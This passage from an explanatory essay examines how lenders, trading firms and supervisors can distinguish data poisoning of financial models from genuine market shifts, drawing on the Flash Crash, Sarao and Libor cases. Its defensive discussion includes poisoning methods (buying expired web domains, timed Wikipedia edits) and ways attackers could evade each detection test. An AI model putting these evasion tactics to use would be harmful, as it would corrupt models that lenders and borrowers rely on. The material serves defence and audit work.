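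In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a federal law against false statements to banks does not cover statements that are misleading but not false. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, he disputed the bill and told a debt-collection agent that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. The lower courts upheld his conviction because the statement was at least misleading. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether his statements were false.

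The justices also cited a 1982 ruling that a bad cheque is not a "false statement", because a cheque is not a factual assertion. Neither is repaying a loan. A ring that answered every question on the application truthfully would therefore probably not break this law, even if its only aim was to mislead the model. Its members would break the law if they lied about what the loans were for.

Bank fraud is a better fit, because it covers schemes to defraud a bank. Prosecutors would have to show that the ring planned to default on the large loans by the time it applied for them, even if it had no such plan when it took out the small ones. Messages between the members would help, as would records showing that one person's money repaid all the small loans. The lender knows the suspects' names in this case and has to prove a plan, whereas it can easily show that the labels in the altered file are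 false but may never learn who changed them.

Manipulation is also hard to prove when a competitor uses real trades to mislead a rival's model. In the EU, the competitor might have to justify trades that sent a misleading signal. US courts have disagreed over whether a trader's purpose alone can make genuine trades manipulative.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in less than five minutes, then recovered almost all of it in the next fifteen. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that no news explained the fall. The crash is a useful test of attribution, even though it was not data poisoning, because investigators had extensive trading records and eventually a confessed manipulator.

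Twelve days after the crash, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, had looked for signs of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism and found no evidence of any, Compliance Week reported. Their final report, published that autumn, attributed the crash to a nervous market and one very large automated sale. An investment firm had set out to sell more than $4 billion worth of E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, in an order for 75,000 contracts. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit."

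Then, in April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in west London. It was the first time they had alleged that manipulation played a part in the crash, according to Fortune (2015). The exchange's order records had existed all along, but the law firm Hagens Berman says in *CFTC Whistleblower Helps CFTC and DOJ Bring Charges* that the cases began with a tip from its client, an outside whistleblower.

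Sarao had used a program that placed several large sell orders at once and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to trade. This made it look as if many people wanted to sell. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that on 6 May the program ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. These orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the market's order book.

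The program's design is strong evidence of intent, because an honest seller has no reason to keep avoiding buyers. Sarao also misled regulators in 2014 by telling them that he used such orders "rarely", although he had placed almost 20,000 of them.

Prosecutors had charged him with 22 offences. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he pleaded guilty to two: one count of wire fraud for a scheme that ran from 2009 to 2014, and one of spoofing for a set of orders on 10 March 2014. He admitted gaining about $12.9 million. The anti-spoofing law was not yet in force on the day of the crash, 6 May 2010. The agreement's statement of facts describes his fake orders that day but does not say that they caused the crash. In a separate civil settlement, he accepted that they had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

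### Did Sarao cause it?

Aldrich and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They examined orders at ten price levels on each side of the market, millisecond by millisecond, and found the imbalance the government had described, but only at prices some distance from the current one. On the days they studied, imbalances that far out had little or no relationship with later price changes. They conclude that the large sale and the nervous market are enough to explain the crash, and that Sarao could not have foreseen it even if his orders did trigger it.

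The timing gives the sceptics some support. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute or two before the steepest fall began. But the government says the imbalance had helped to drive buyers away, and they need not have returned at once.

A government expert disagreed with Aldrich and colleagues about the effect of distant orders. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) offers some theoretical support for the government's side. It finds that spoofing can be profitable away from the best price, where fake orders are less likely to trade, provided that other traders react to them. It is harder to establish whether traders did react in 2010. Aldrich and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that some trading programs monitored distant orders, because nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked. An average over several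 days could also miss a reaction that occurs only when the market is under strain.

*Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) offers newer evidence from a model that traded on order imbalances during a crash on 10 October 2025. When a large buy order appeared, the model sharply raised its price forecast and immediately acted on it. This shows how a trading program can respond to a single order, but that order was close to the current price, unlike most of those from Sarao's program.

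Other researchers have offered explanations that don't involve a manipulator. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) lists several, including delays in the price data that exchanges sent out. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that Sarao's share of the blame was still in dispute when he was sentenced in January 2020.

Part of the dispute is about what "contributed" means. Suppose the chance of a crash that afternoon was $p_0$ without Sarao's orders and $p_1$ with them. If the orders could only make a crash more likely, the probability that they made the difference, given that a crash happened, is

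$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

If the orders raised the chance from 4% to 5%, this is 20%. They would have contributed to the risk, but the crash would probably have happened anyway. They would be the more likely explanation only if they had more than doubled the chance. Nobody can measure $p_0$ or $p_1$ because nobody can rerun that afternoon.

Prosecutors didn't need those numbers, since spoofing and fraud are crimes whether or not a market crashes. The Sarao case therefore settled who had placed fake orders and why, but not what caused the crash.

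The second task may be easier with a poisoned credit model. A lender that still has its data and code can correct the 400 labels, retrain the model and rerun every application. Suppose the corrected model would have refused 900 of the 1,000 extra borrowers, and 235 of those 900 defaulted. The lender can attribute those 235 defaults to the false labels without knowing who changed the labels. The other 15 defaults would probably have happened anyway.

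### The cost of being wrong

Blaming the wrong party does two kinds of damage at once, because it harms an innocent firm and leaves the real attacker free to try again. Whether a suspicion is strong enough to act on depends on the action. Suppose a guilty servicer would cause another €2 million of losses unless the lender acted, and any of the actions below would prevent them. If *p* is the probability that the servicer is guilty and *F* is the cost of acting against an innocent one, in millions of euros, acting is worthwhile when

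$$p>\frac{F}{F+2}$$

| Action | Cost if the servicer is innocent | Probability of guilt needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using the file while checking it | €50,000 | 2.4% |
| End the contract | €1 million | 33% |
| Accuse the servicer publicly | €10 million | 83% |

The costs are invented, but a suspicion far too weak to support an accusation can easily justify setting the data aside. A criminal conviction requires more certainty than any of these actions, regardless of the calculation.

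A public report can lead people to blame a firm it doesn't name. The official report on the Flash Crash called the large seller only a "large fundamental investor", but the press widely identified it as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, according to CNNMoney (2010). The company, which nobody had accused of a crime, had said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

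A public claim of poisoning could also do harm. If a regulator announced that someone had corrupted a widely used credit feed, lenders might stop making loans until they had checked their models, and investors might sell shares in every bank that used the feed. Someone who wanted that reaction could provoke it by planting convincing evidence of poisoning, without actually poisoning anything.

Keeping quiet also does harm, because other users of the feed can't protect themselves. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing details improves defences and brings in evidence from outside experts. But publishing also warns the attackers. When the security company Kaspersky published its report on a spying operation called Careto in 2014, the operators shut the operation down within an hour. A regulator could reduce both problems by first telling the affected banks privately which records to set aside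 and which logs to keep.

### Acting without a name

Many useful measures don't require identifying a culprit. During the Flash Crash, the Chicago exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in E-mini futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover almost immediately. Aldrich and colleagues caution that the halt may not have caused the recovery, since a fault in share-price reporting was corrected at about the same time. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. In June 2010, months before the official report and years before Sarao was publicly named, the SEC approved new trading pauses for individual shares.

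Bank supervisors can similarly press a bank to correct its data, restrict a model or set aside more capital on the grounds that the model is unreliable. The Equifax settlements also didn't depend on finding anyone who meant harm. US banks must report some suspected crimes even when they can't identify a suspect, though the usual threshold is then $25,000 instead of $5,000.

But regulators can do only so much without knowing who is responsible. TaoSecurity's *Five Reasons Attribution Matters* (2014) accepts that governments can fund better defences without identifying an attacker, but argues that arrests, sanctions and diplomacy all depend on knowing who it is. A court froze Sarao's assets in 2015, which it could not have done without knowing who he was. The trading pauses that followed the Flash Crash did not stop him. According to the CFTC (2015), he was still manipulating the market on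 6 April 2015, almost five years after the crash and about two weeks before his arrest.

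## What monitoring could tell manipulation from a real shift?

A real shift shows up in many places, and an attacker seldom controls all of them. In a recession, unemployment rises, more borrowers default, the lender receives less money and other lenders also lose money, but an employee who edits a loan file changes only that file. The most useful tests compare a suspicious change with evidence that the suspected attacker could not have altered.

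Outside evidence is also the way around the identification argument, which covers only tests on the loan file itself. Let *D* be the loan file, *E* the evidence from elsewhere, *T* tampering and *R* a real shift. Then

$$\frac{P(T\mid D,E)}{P(R\mid D,E)}=\frac{P(E\mid T,D)}{P(E\mid R,D)}\times\frac{P(T\mid D)}{P(R\mid D)}$$

Suppose recorded defaults double but official unemployment doesn't rise. If unemployment stays flat in 90% of attacks and only 10% of real shifts of this kind, flat unemployment is 9 times as likely under an attack as under a real shift. A lender that had put the odds of tampering at 1 to 100 should now raise them to 9 to 100, or a probability of about 8%. That is far from proof, but it could justify checking some loan files.

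### Checking labels against the money

In the earlier example, the altered file listed 1,900 of the builders' loans as repaid, 400 of them falsely. An auditor who checked a random 20 of the 1,900 against the original payment records would have a 99% chance of finding at least one false label, and would find about four on average. A random sample of 100 from the whole loan book would have only a 33% chance of finding any, so an audit works much better once another test has identified a suspicious segment.

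A lender with electronic payment records can also check every label against them automatically. If the 400 borrowers still owed €8,000 each, the file would imply €3.2 million in repayments that never reached the lender's accounts. The main difficulty is linking systems that may identify the same loan in different ways.

This test only detects false labels, so it can't catch the ring of borrowers who really did repay their small loans. An insider could defeat it by also altering the payment records, although those have to agree with the lender's bank balance. A dishonest loan servicer could defeat it more easily if the auditor asks the servicer for the supporting documents, because it can falsify both the labels and the documents. The auditor should get the payment records from the bank that received the money.

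### Comparing vendors, and the firms that use them

A lender can test a data feed by buying the same information from a second vendor. Two credit bureaus normally give the same person different scores because they hold different records, so the lender should watch whether the average gap changes. If the gap has a standard deviation of 30 points, chance would rarely move the average for 5,000 applicants by more than about 0.8 points. A move of 2 points would stand out, and the Equifax error of 2022 could have shifted the average mortgage score from the affected server by at most about that much.

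A change in the gap between two vendors' scores shows that something happened at one vendor, while a recession would tend to move both scores. The change doesn't show which vendor is wrong, or whether one of them has improved its formula. To make the comparison, the lender has to pay for a second vendor's scores, at least for a sample of applicants. An attacker could defeat the comparison by corrupting a source that both vendors use, such as a servicer that reports to both bureaus.

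*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends a similar approach for data from the web. A developer might trust a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites, which would force an attacker to corrupt many sites. A trading firm could treat company news the same way, but 50 websites that copied one false story would count as a single source.

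Comparing lenders can help separate the effect of a data feed from that of the economy. Suppose the gap between actual and predicted default rates grows by 1.2 percentage points in a year among lenders that use a certain feed, and by 0.7 points among lenders that don't. The economy probably explains about 0.7 points of the first group's increase, which leaves 0.5 points for the feed or some other difference between the groups. If the feed is popular with small lenders, for example, a downturn among small businesses could produce the same result.

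A lender normally can't run this test, because it would need its competitors' results. An attacker could also choose a feed that nearly every lender uses, which would leave few firms to compare with.

### Looking for changes that are too narrow

Checking results by segment helps show whether a change is narrow or broad. If recorded defaults fall among self-employed builders in one region, the lender can check defaults among self-employed builders in the next region and among employees of building firms in the first. A construction boom would probably lower defaults in those groups too.

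The difficulty is that there are so many segments to check. Ten traits with five values each produce 15,000 combinations of three traits. Suppose a lender checks 10,000 segments of 100 loans, each with a forecast default rate of 5%, and will accept only about one false alarm in every ten rounds of checks. It then has to ignore any segment with fewer than 17 defaults. A segment with a real default rate of 25%, like the builders, would reach 17 defaults 98% of the time, but one with a real rate of 10%, double the forecast, would do so only 2% of the time.

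An attacker can therefore hide by keeping the damage in each segment modest, or by using a combination of traits that the lender doesn't check. The lender also has to wait for outcomes before running segment checks, unless it applies them to scores and approvals. Checking those gives an earlier warning but doesn't show whether the new decisions are wrong.

### Going back to older data

A recession this year can't change whether a borrower repaid a loan that closed four years ago. If a lender has kept a trusted copy of its old loan file, it can compare it with the current version and ask for a reason for every changed label. Some changes will be legitimate, such as corrections after a customer's complaint, but 400 changes from "defaulted" to "repaid" in one segment would be hard to explain.

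The lender can also train a second model on the old copy of the data and give both models the same applications. If the other settings were kept the same, any disagreement must come from the newer data. With copies from each of the last 16 quarters, the lender could find the quarter in which a decision changed, as long as it changed only once. This would take about four rounds of retraining, each halving the range of possible quarters.

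Knowing when a change began doesn't establish its cause, because a real shift and a ring of borrowers can both begin in the same quarter. While the lender investigates, it could use the more cautious of the two scores for the disputed segment or limit the size of new loans. If the shift turns out to be real, the lender will have lost business from good borrowers. Retraining a small credit model costs very little, but retraining a large language model may be unaffordable.

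An attacker could defeat this test by corrupting the data before the lender makes the copy, gaining access to the copy, or waiting until the lender replaces that copy with a newer one.

### Training on separate portions

If a lender trains a separate model on each broker's loans, a false file from one broker affects only one model, while a real shift should affect most of them. Suppose ten brokers each supplied 200 loans to builders, with a real default rate of 25%. Each broker's recorded rate would usually fall between about 19% and 31%, so a broker whose records showed 5% would stand out.

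Splitting the loans at random can instead limit how many votes a few poisoned loans change. Suppose 25 models, each trained on a different portion, reject an application by 20 votes to 5. An attacker would have to change at least eight votes to get an approval. If each loan went into only one portion, that would take at least eight poisoned loans in eight different portions. NSA recommends combining several models because poisoned data may reach only some of them.

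The ring of borrowers took out 80 loans. Randomly splitting the training data into 25 portions would put about three of those loans in each, along with fewer than two honest loans with the same traits. Every model would learn that this combination of traits was safe, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable than it was. Splitting by broker would work better unless the ring had used several brokers.

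Each model in either scheme learns from less data, so it will usually be less accurate. The lender also has to know which split to try. If one employee changed labels on loans from every broker, the useful split would be by the login that last edited each record, which is possible only if the lender kept a log of those edits.

### What outside prices revealed about Libor

The Libor scandal is a real-world test of the idea that a false number should conflict with evidence that whoever reports it doesn't control. For dollar Libor in 2008, 16 large banks each submitted the rate at which they said they could borrow from other banks. The administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the other eight. Each bank chose the rate it submitted but didn't set the price investors paid to insure against its default.

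According to Hou and Skeie, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, regulators and market observers noticed from 2007 that Libor was out of line with other market prices. On 29 May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that several banks' Libor figures were well below what the cost of default insurance implied. The newspaper suggested that the banks might be trying to avoid looking desperate for cash, but added that its "analysis doesn't prove that banks are lying or manipulating Libor" (quoted in Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, *Libor manipulation?*, 2012).

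That caution was sensible, because the two prices measured slightly different things. The default insurance usually covered five years, while Libor loans lasted a year at most. A lender could reasonably think a bank was likely to survive three months but not five years. *Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies*, a later study by Federal Reserve economists, used individual banks' figures and allowed for possible misreporting. It found that misreporting was large at times, but that on average most of the extra interest banks paid each other reflected liquidity (how easily lenders could get cash when they needed it) rather than the risk of default.

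Abrantes-Metz and colleagues released a first version of their study in August 2008. *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?*, a later article by two of them, describes how they applied statistical screens to data from January 2007 to May 2008 and found several unexpected patterns. A second team reported more in 2010. Such screens can identify figures that need explaining but can't show who asked for those figures or why.

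The proof of Libor manipulation came from inside the banks. In June 2012 Barclays was fined $450 million for trying to push Libor both up and down for at least four years up to 2009, according to McGraw Hill's *The LIBOR scandal*. In one email exchange, a trader asked for the three-month rate to be as high as possible. The employee who submitted the figures offered 5.37%, and the trader replied that 5.36% would do.

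Those two figures differed by a hundredth of a percentage point. If one of the eight averaged figures moved by that much, Libor would move by an eighth as much. On $10 billion of three-month contracts, that would be worth about $31,000. Default-insurance prices could expose large understatements during a crisis, but they were far too imprecise to reveal the small daily favours to traders, which at Barclays had begun at least two years before outsiders noticed anything wrong.

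The fine came roughly four years after the newspaper's article. A lender that waited that long for certainty about its credit model would probably have retrained it several times on the suspect data. Comparisons like these are better used to decide which records to preserve and whom to question.

### Why most alarms will be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if poisoning is rare. Suppose that a group of banks experiences 100 real shifts for every poisoning attack, and that a test catches 90% of attacks but also flags 5% of real shifts. On average it will flag 0.9 attacks and 5 real shifts, so the share of flags that are correct is

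$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+5}\approx15\%$$

If the banks apply a second test to the flagged cases, with the same accuracy and independent errors, both tests will flag 0.81 attacks and 0.25 real shifts. About 76% of the remaining flags will then be correct, but the banks will miss 19% of attacks instead of 10%. If they instead ran both tests on every case and investigated any that either test flagged, they would catch 99% of attacks, but only about 9% of flags would be correct.

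The improvement to 76% depends on the two tests' false alarms being independent. Suppose a lender monitors its scores with the PSI and its approval rate with a second statistic. An advertising campaign that attracts an unusual group of applicants could set off both. The last column of the table assumes that the second test wrongly flags 60% of the real shifts that the first test wrongly flagged, instead of 5%.

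| Real shifts per attack | Correct flags, one test | Two independent tests | Two tests that share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 97% | 73% |
| 100 | 15% | 76% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 24% | 2.6% |

Two tests on the same data also share blind spots, because any rule for combining them is another test on that data. An audit of payment records is more likely to make mistakes that are independent of the file test's, but a change in the lender's definition of default could still set off both.

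Nobody knows the ratio of real shifts to attacks, and it probably differs between a card-fraud model and a mortgage model. In practice, the order of the tests matters more than this ratio. A lender can start with the automatic comparison of labels and payments, which costs little to repeat, and save interviews and outside experts for cases that fail several checks.

Korycki and Krawczyk explain that drift detectors usually give two levels of signal. At the first, the system starts storing recent data and training a replacement model in the background. At the second, it puts the replacement into service. A bank could require a person to check the stored data against an outside source before the replacement goes into service.

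### A rule of thumb that needs care

The NSA offers a simpler way to tell the two apart, based on how quickly a model's performance changes. A slow change is more likely to be ordinary drift, while an abrupt one is more likely to be an attack, because intruders often want quick and significant effects.

I would not use the speed of a change to identify manipulation of financial models. The pandemic changed borrowers' circumstances within weeks, and the Equifax error began on a single day without an attacker. One of the NSA document's examples of ordinary drift, a data field that switches from miles to kilometres, would also appear overnight. Manipulation can also be gradual. The thief in the experiment by Paladini and colleagues tried larger transfers only after smaller ones had succeeded, and an attacker who knew that abrupt changes were treated as suspicious would have a reason to go slowly.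 An abrupt change still deserves a check, whatever its cause, because it can do a lot of damage quickly.

The same document recommends regularly retraining on current data to deal with drift. That is sound advice for a real shift, but a lender should first test whether the new data is genuine.

### The records that the tests need

Most of these tests are impossible without records that a lender must start keeping before it suspects anything. NSA recommends that each original dataset carry a digital signature and that anyone who later revises the data sign the revision. The organisation should store these changes in a ledger that users can add to but not rewrite. One common way to build such a ledger is to give each entry a code that depends on the previous one:

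$$h_t=H(h_{t-1},r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the new entry and *H* is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that changes completely if someone alters a single character. An employee who secretly edited an old entry would have to recalculate every later code, and anyone with a copy of the latest code would notice the change. The NSA advises checking the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the organisation should stop training and audit the whole database.

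With this system, the 400 label changes would carry the employee's signature. The signature would show where the false data entered and which account was used, though someone else might have stolen the key. For each change, the log should also record the old and new labels, the time, the stated reason and the supporting document. No one who can change labels should be able to change the log.

If a servicer signs the files it delivers, the lender can also check who sent a file and whether it has changed since, even if the servicer no longer has its own copy. A file with a valid signature may still contain false data.

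Checking web data against a hash of the original content catches some poisoning attacks but misses others. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and replace its content. NSA reports that enough control for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. The hash check catches this attack because the replacement won't match. Another attacker might edit Wikipedia just before it publishes one of its twice-monthly copies. NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A hash would not help, because the false text would be part of the official copy.

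Lenders also need to keep the old datasets and checkpoints that tracing tools rely on. Storing them costs little for a credit model, since a file of 100,000 loans with 200 features each takes up about 160 megabytes, and ten years of quarterly copies would fit on an ordinary memory stick. A language model with 13 billion parameters needs much more space, about 26 gigabytes for each checkpoint.

Keeping logs for a year is not enough. If an employee changes labels in January and the lender retrains the model in July, the first full set of twelve-month outcomes for the retrained model arrives 18 months after the labels were changed.

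### The privacy objection

A permanent ledger of borrowers' details would be hard to reconcile with data protection law. *In data we trust?*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Crisanto, Currat and colleagues (2026), describes two common principles. An organisation should collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and should delete or anonymise the data once it has achieved that purpose. Many laws also let people have wrong data corrected and, in some cases, have their data erased.

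Lenders can reduce the conflict between keeping training data for investigations and deleting personal data. A lender could state from the start that it keeps training data to investigate errors and fraud, set a fixed retention period, and replace names with codes, storing the key separately. The ledger could hold only hashes, with the personal data in a separate database that allows deletion. After a deletion, the hash would still show that a record had existed, but investigators could no longer read the record or use it to retrain the model. The NSA also accepts that an organisation may need to delete old material from an otherwise permanent database.

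Anonymisation is a weaker solution than it may seem, because the audit is impossible unless someone can connect a label to a particular person's payments.

### What the sector's own frameworks ask for

In February 2026 the US Treasury announced a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in finance. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, and the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit group of financial firms and trade associations, publishes it. It adapts NIST's general framework for AI risk and contains 230 control objectives, which are outcomes an institution should achieve.

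How many of the objectives apply depends on how much the institution uses AI. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), by consultants who contributed to the framework, explains that a questionnaire places each firm in one of four stages. Firms at the first stage have 21 objectives to consider, and those at the last have all 230. The questions cover matters such as the business impact of the firm's AI, its use of outside suppliers and the sensitivity of its data.

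The objectives fall under NIST's four headings, with 81 on governance, 47 on identifying where AI is used and what could go wrong, 59 on measurement, and 43 on managing the risks. For each objective, a reference guide gives five example controls and four examples of evidence that a control works. The topics include data quality and security. According to the law firm Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, many controls call for named owners and evidence that should stand up to an audit, and state regulators look to such guidance for good practice.

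The framework could lead a bank to create many of the records described above. But KPMG calls its implementation guidance a starting point and says the framework is not a complete catalogue of AI risks or controls. A bank still has to choose its own tests and decide how many false alarms to accept. The framework also draws on the 2011 US guidance that SR 26-2 replaced, so a bank that uses both the framework and SR 26-2 has to work out how they fit together.

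The FINOS catalogue entry *Data Poisoning* points to a more direct control, also from FINOS, under which all data used to train a model, fine-tune it or answer its users' questions should come from trusted and approved sources. This helps against unknown websites but does less to stop a dishonest employee at an approved servicer. Another FINOS entry, *Foundation-model training and fine-tuning data poisoning*, warns that tampering with third-party feeds can go unnoticed "until a major failure".

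The data "nutrition label" is meant to show a bank what it is buying. In 2024 the Treasury reported that financial institutions wanted a standard description of vendors' generative AI systems, showing what data had trained them (The Washington Times, 2024). The industry's coordinating council and PNC, a large US bank, released their version in March 2026, with a video that firms can use to persuade their own staff. ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026) describes the label as a recommended, structured way to evaluate the quality of data for AI. By September the idea was starting to catch on, Crosman (2026) reported in *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?*

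A label that lists a vendor's sources would help a bank choose a second vendor with different ones, which the comparison test requires. The label would not detect poisoning by itself. If someone corrupted a feed after the vendor completed the label, the label would stay the same. NSA suggests going further and asking suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. A supplier that doesn't know its data is poisoned could still honestly sign that statement.

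### What only a supervisor could add

A bank sees its own errors and perhaps those of its vendors, but a supervisor can ask many banks the same question and compare their answers without showing any bank its competitors' data.

Suppose a supervisor oversees 20 lenders, and five of them report an unexplained fall in predicted defaults among builders. Four of the five are among the six lenders that use a particular feed. If the feed were unrelated to the fall, the chance of at least four of the five using it would be about 1.4%. A recession that affected all the lenders would not explain this pattern, because the calculation takes the total of five as given. But a supervisor that ran the same check on 100 vendors would expect one or two such coincidences, so it should treat the result as a reason to audit the feed.

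This calculation requires knowing who uses which vendor and where the vendors get their data. Crisanto and colleagues report that firms can see little of the data along the AI supply chain and that a few providers dominate parts of the market. They suggest that supervisors could ask for more transparency about where data comes from and expect closer monitoring of suppliers. The registers that EU firms already keep contain some of this information, but they may miss suppliers' suppliers.

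Supervisors could also collect confidential reports of suspected manipulation. The reporting rules described earlier mostly apply once a bank has decided that a serious incident has happened, and a bank that sees only a 15% chance of manipulation usually hasn't decided that. If four banks each reported a 15% suspicion about the same feed, the supervisor could see a pattern that no single bank could. The supervisor would have to accept mistaken reports without penalty and check each report before acting on it, since a vendor's competitor could encourage false ones.

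Finally, supervisors could organise poisoning exercises. A test team would alter some labels in a copy of a bank's data, and the bank's staff would try to work out what had happened. Other staff would get unaltered data from a real shift, such as the pandemic, to measure false alarms. Without such trials, figures like 90% and 5% are only assumptions. If staff caught 18 of 20 attacks, the true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, and it would apply only to the kinds of attack the test team had thought of.

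DORA sets a precedent for this kind of exercise by requiring some large EU financial firms to let testers attack their live systems, usually at least every three years. A poisoning exercise should use a copy instead, because a mistake in a live credit model could harm real borrowers.

### Cost and competition

Suppose a programme of audits and comparisons costs a lender €30,000 a year and would prevent €1 million of losses from a successful attack. The programme pays for itself only if the chance of such an attack is above 3% a year, and nobody can show that it is. A small lender might reasonably decide to spend the money elsewhere.

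Several of the tests also catch honest mistakes, which are common, so the case for them doesn't depend on how often attacks happen. Comparing labels with payments would find a faulty import as easily as a dishonest employee. Comparing data from different credit bureaus could have warned lenders about the Equifax error weeks before they heard about it. Training many separate models or keeping every checkpoint of a language model is harder to justify, because most of the benefit comes only if there is an attack.

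If lenders exchanged approval rates and loss forecasts for each segment, they could use the figures to avoid competing for the same customers, which could break competition law. Trading firms have even more to lose from sharing, because a description of the data behind a model can reveal the firm's strategy. A supervisor could avoid most of these problems by collecting the figures itself and sending back only warnings about a data source, not the results of individual firms.

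A central map of vendors is risky because it would show an intruder which feed reaches the most banks. Supervisors may also be tempted to steer every bank towards the suppliers with the best records. That could improve the average quality of data, but it would weaken the comparison between users and non-users of a feed, because fewer firms would be non-users.
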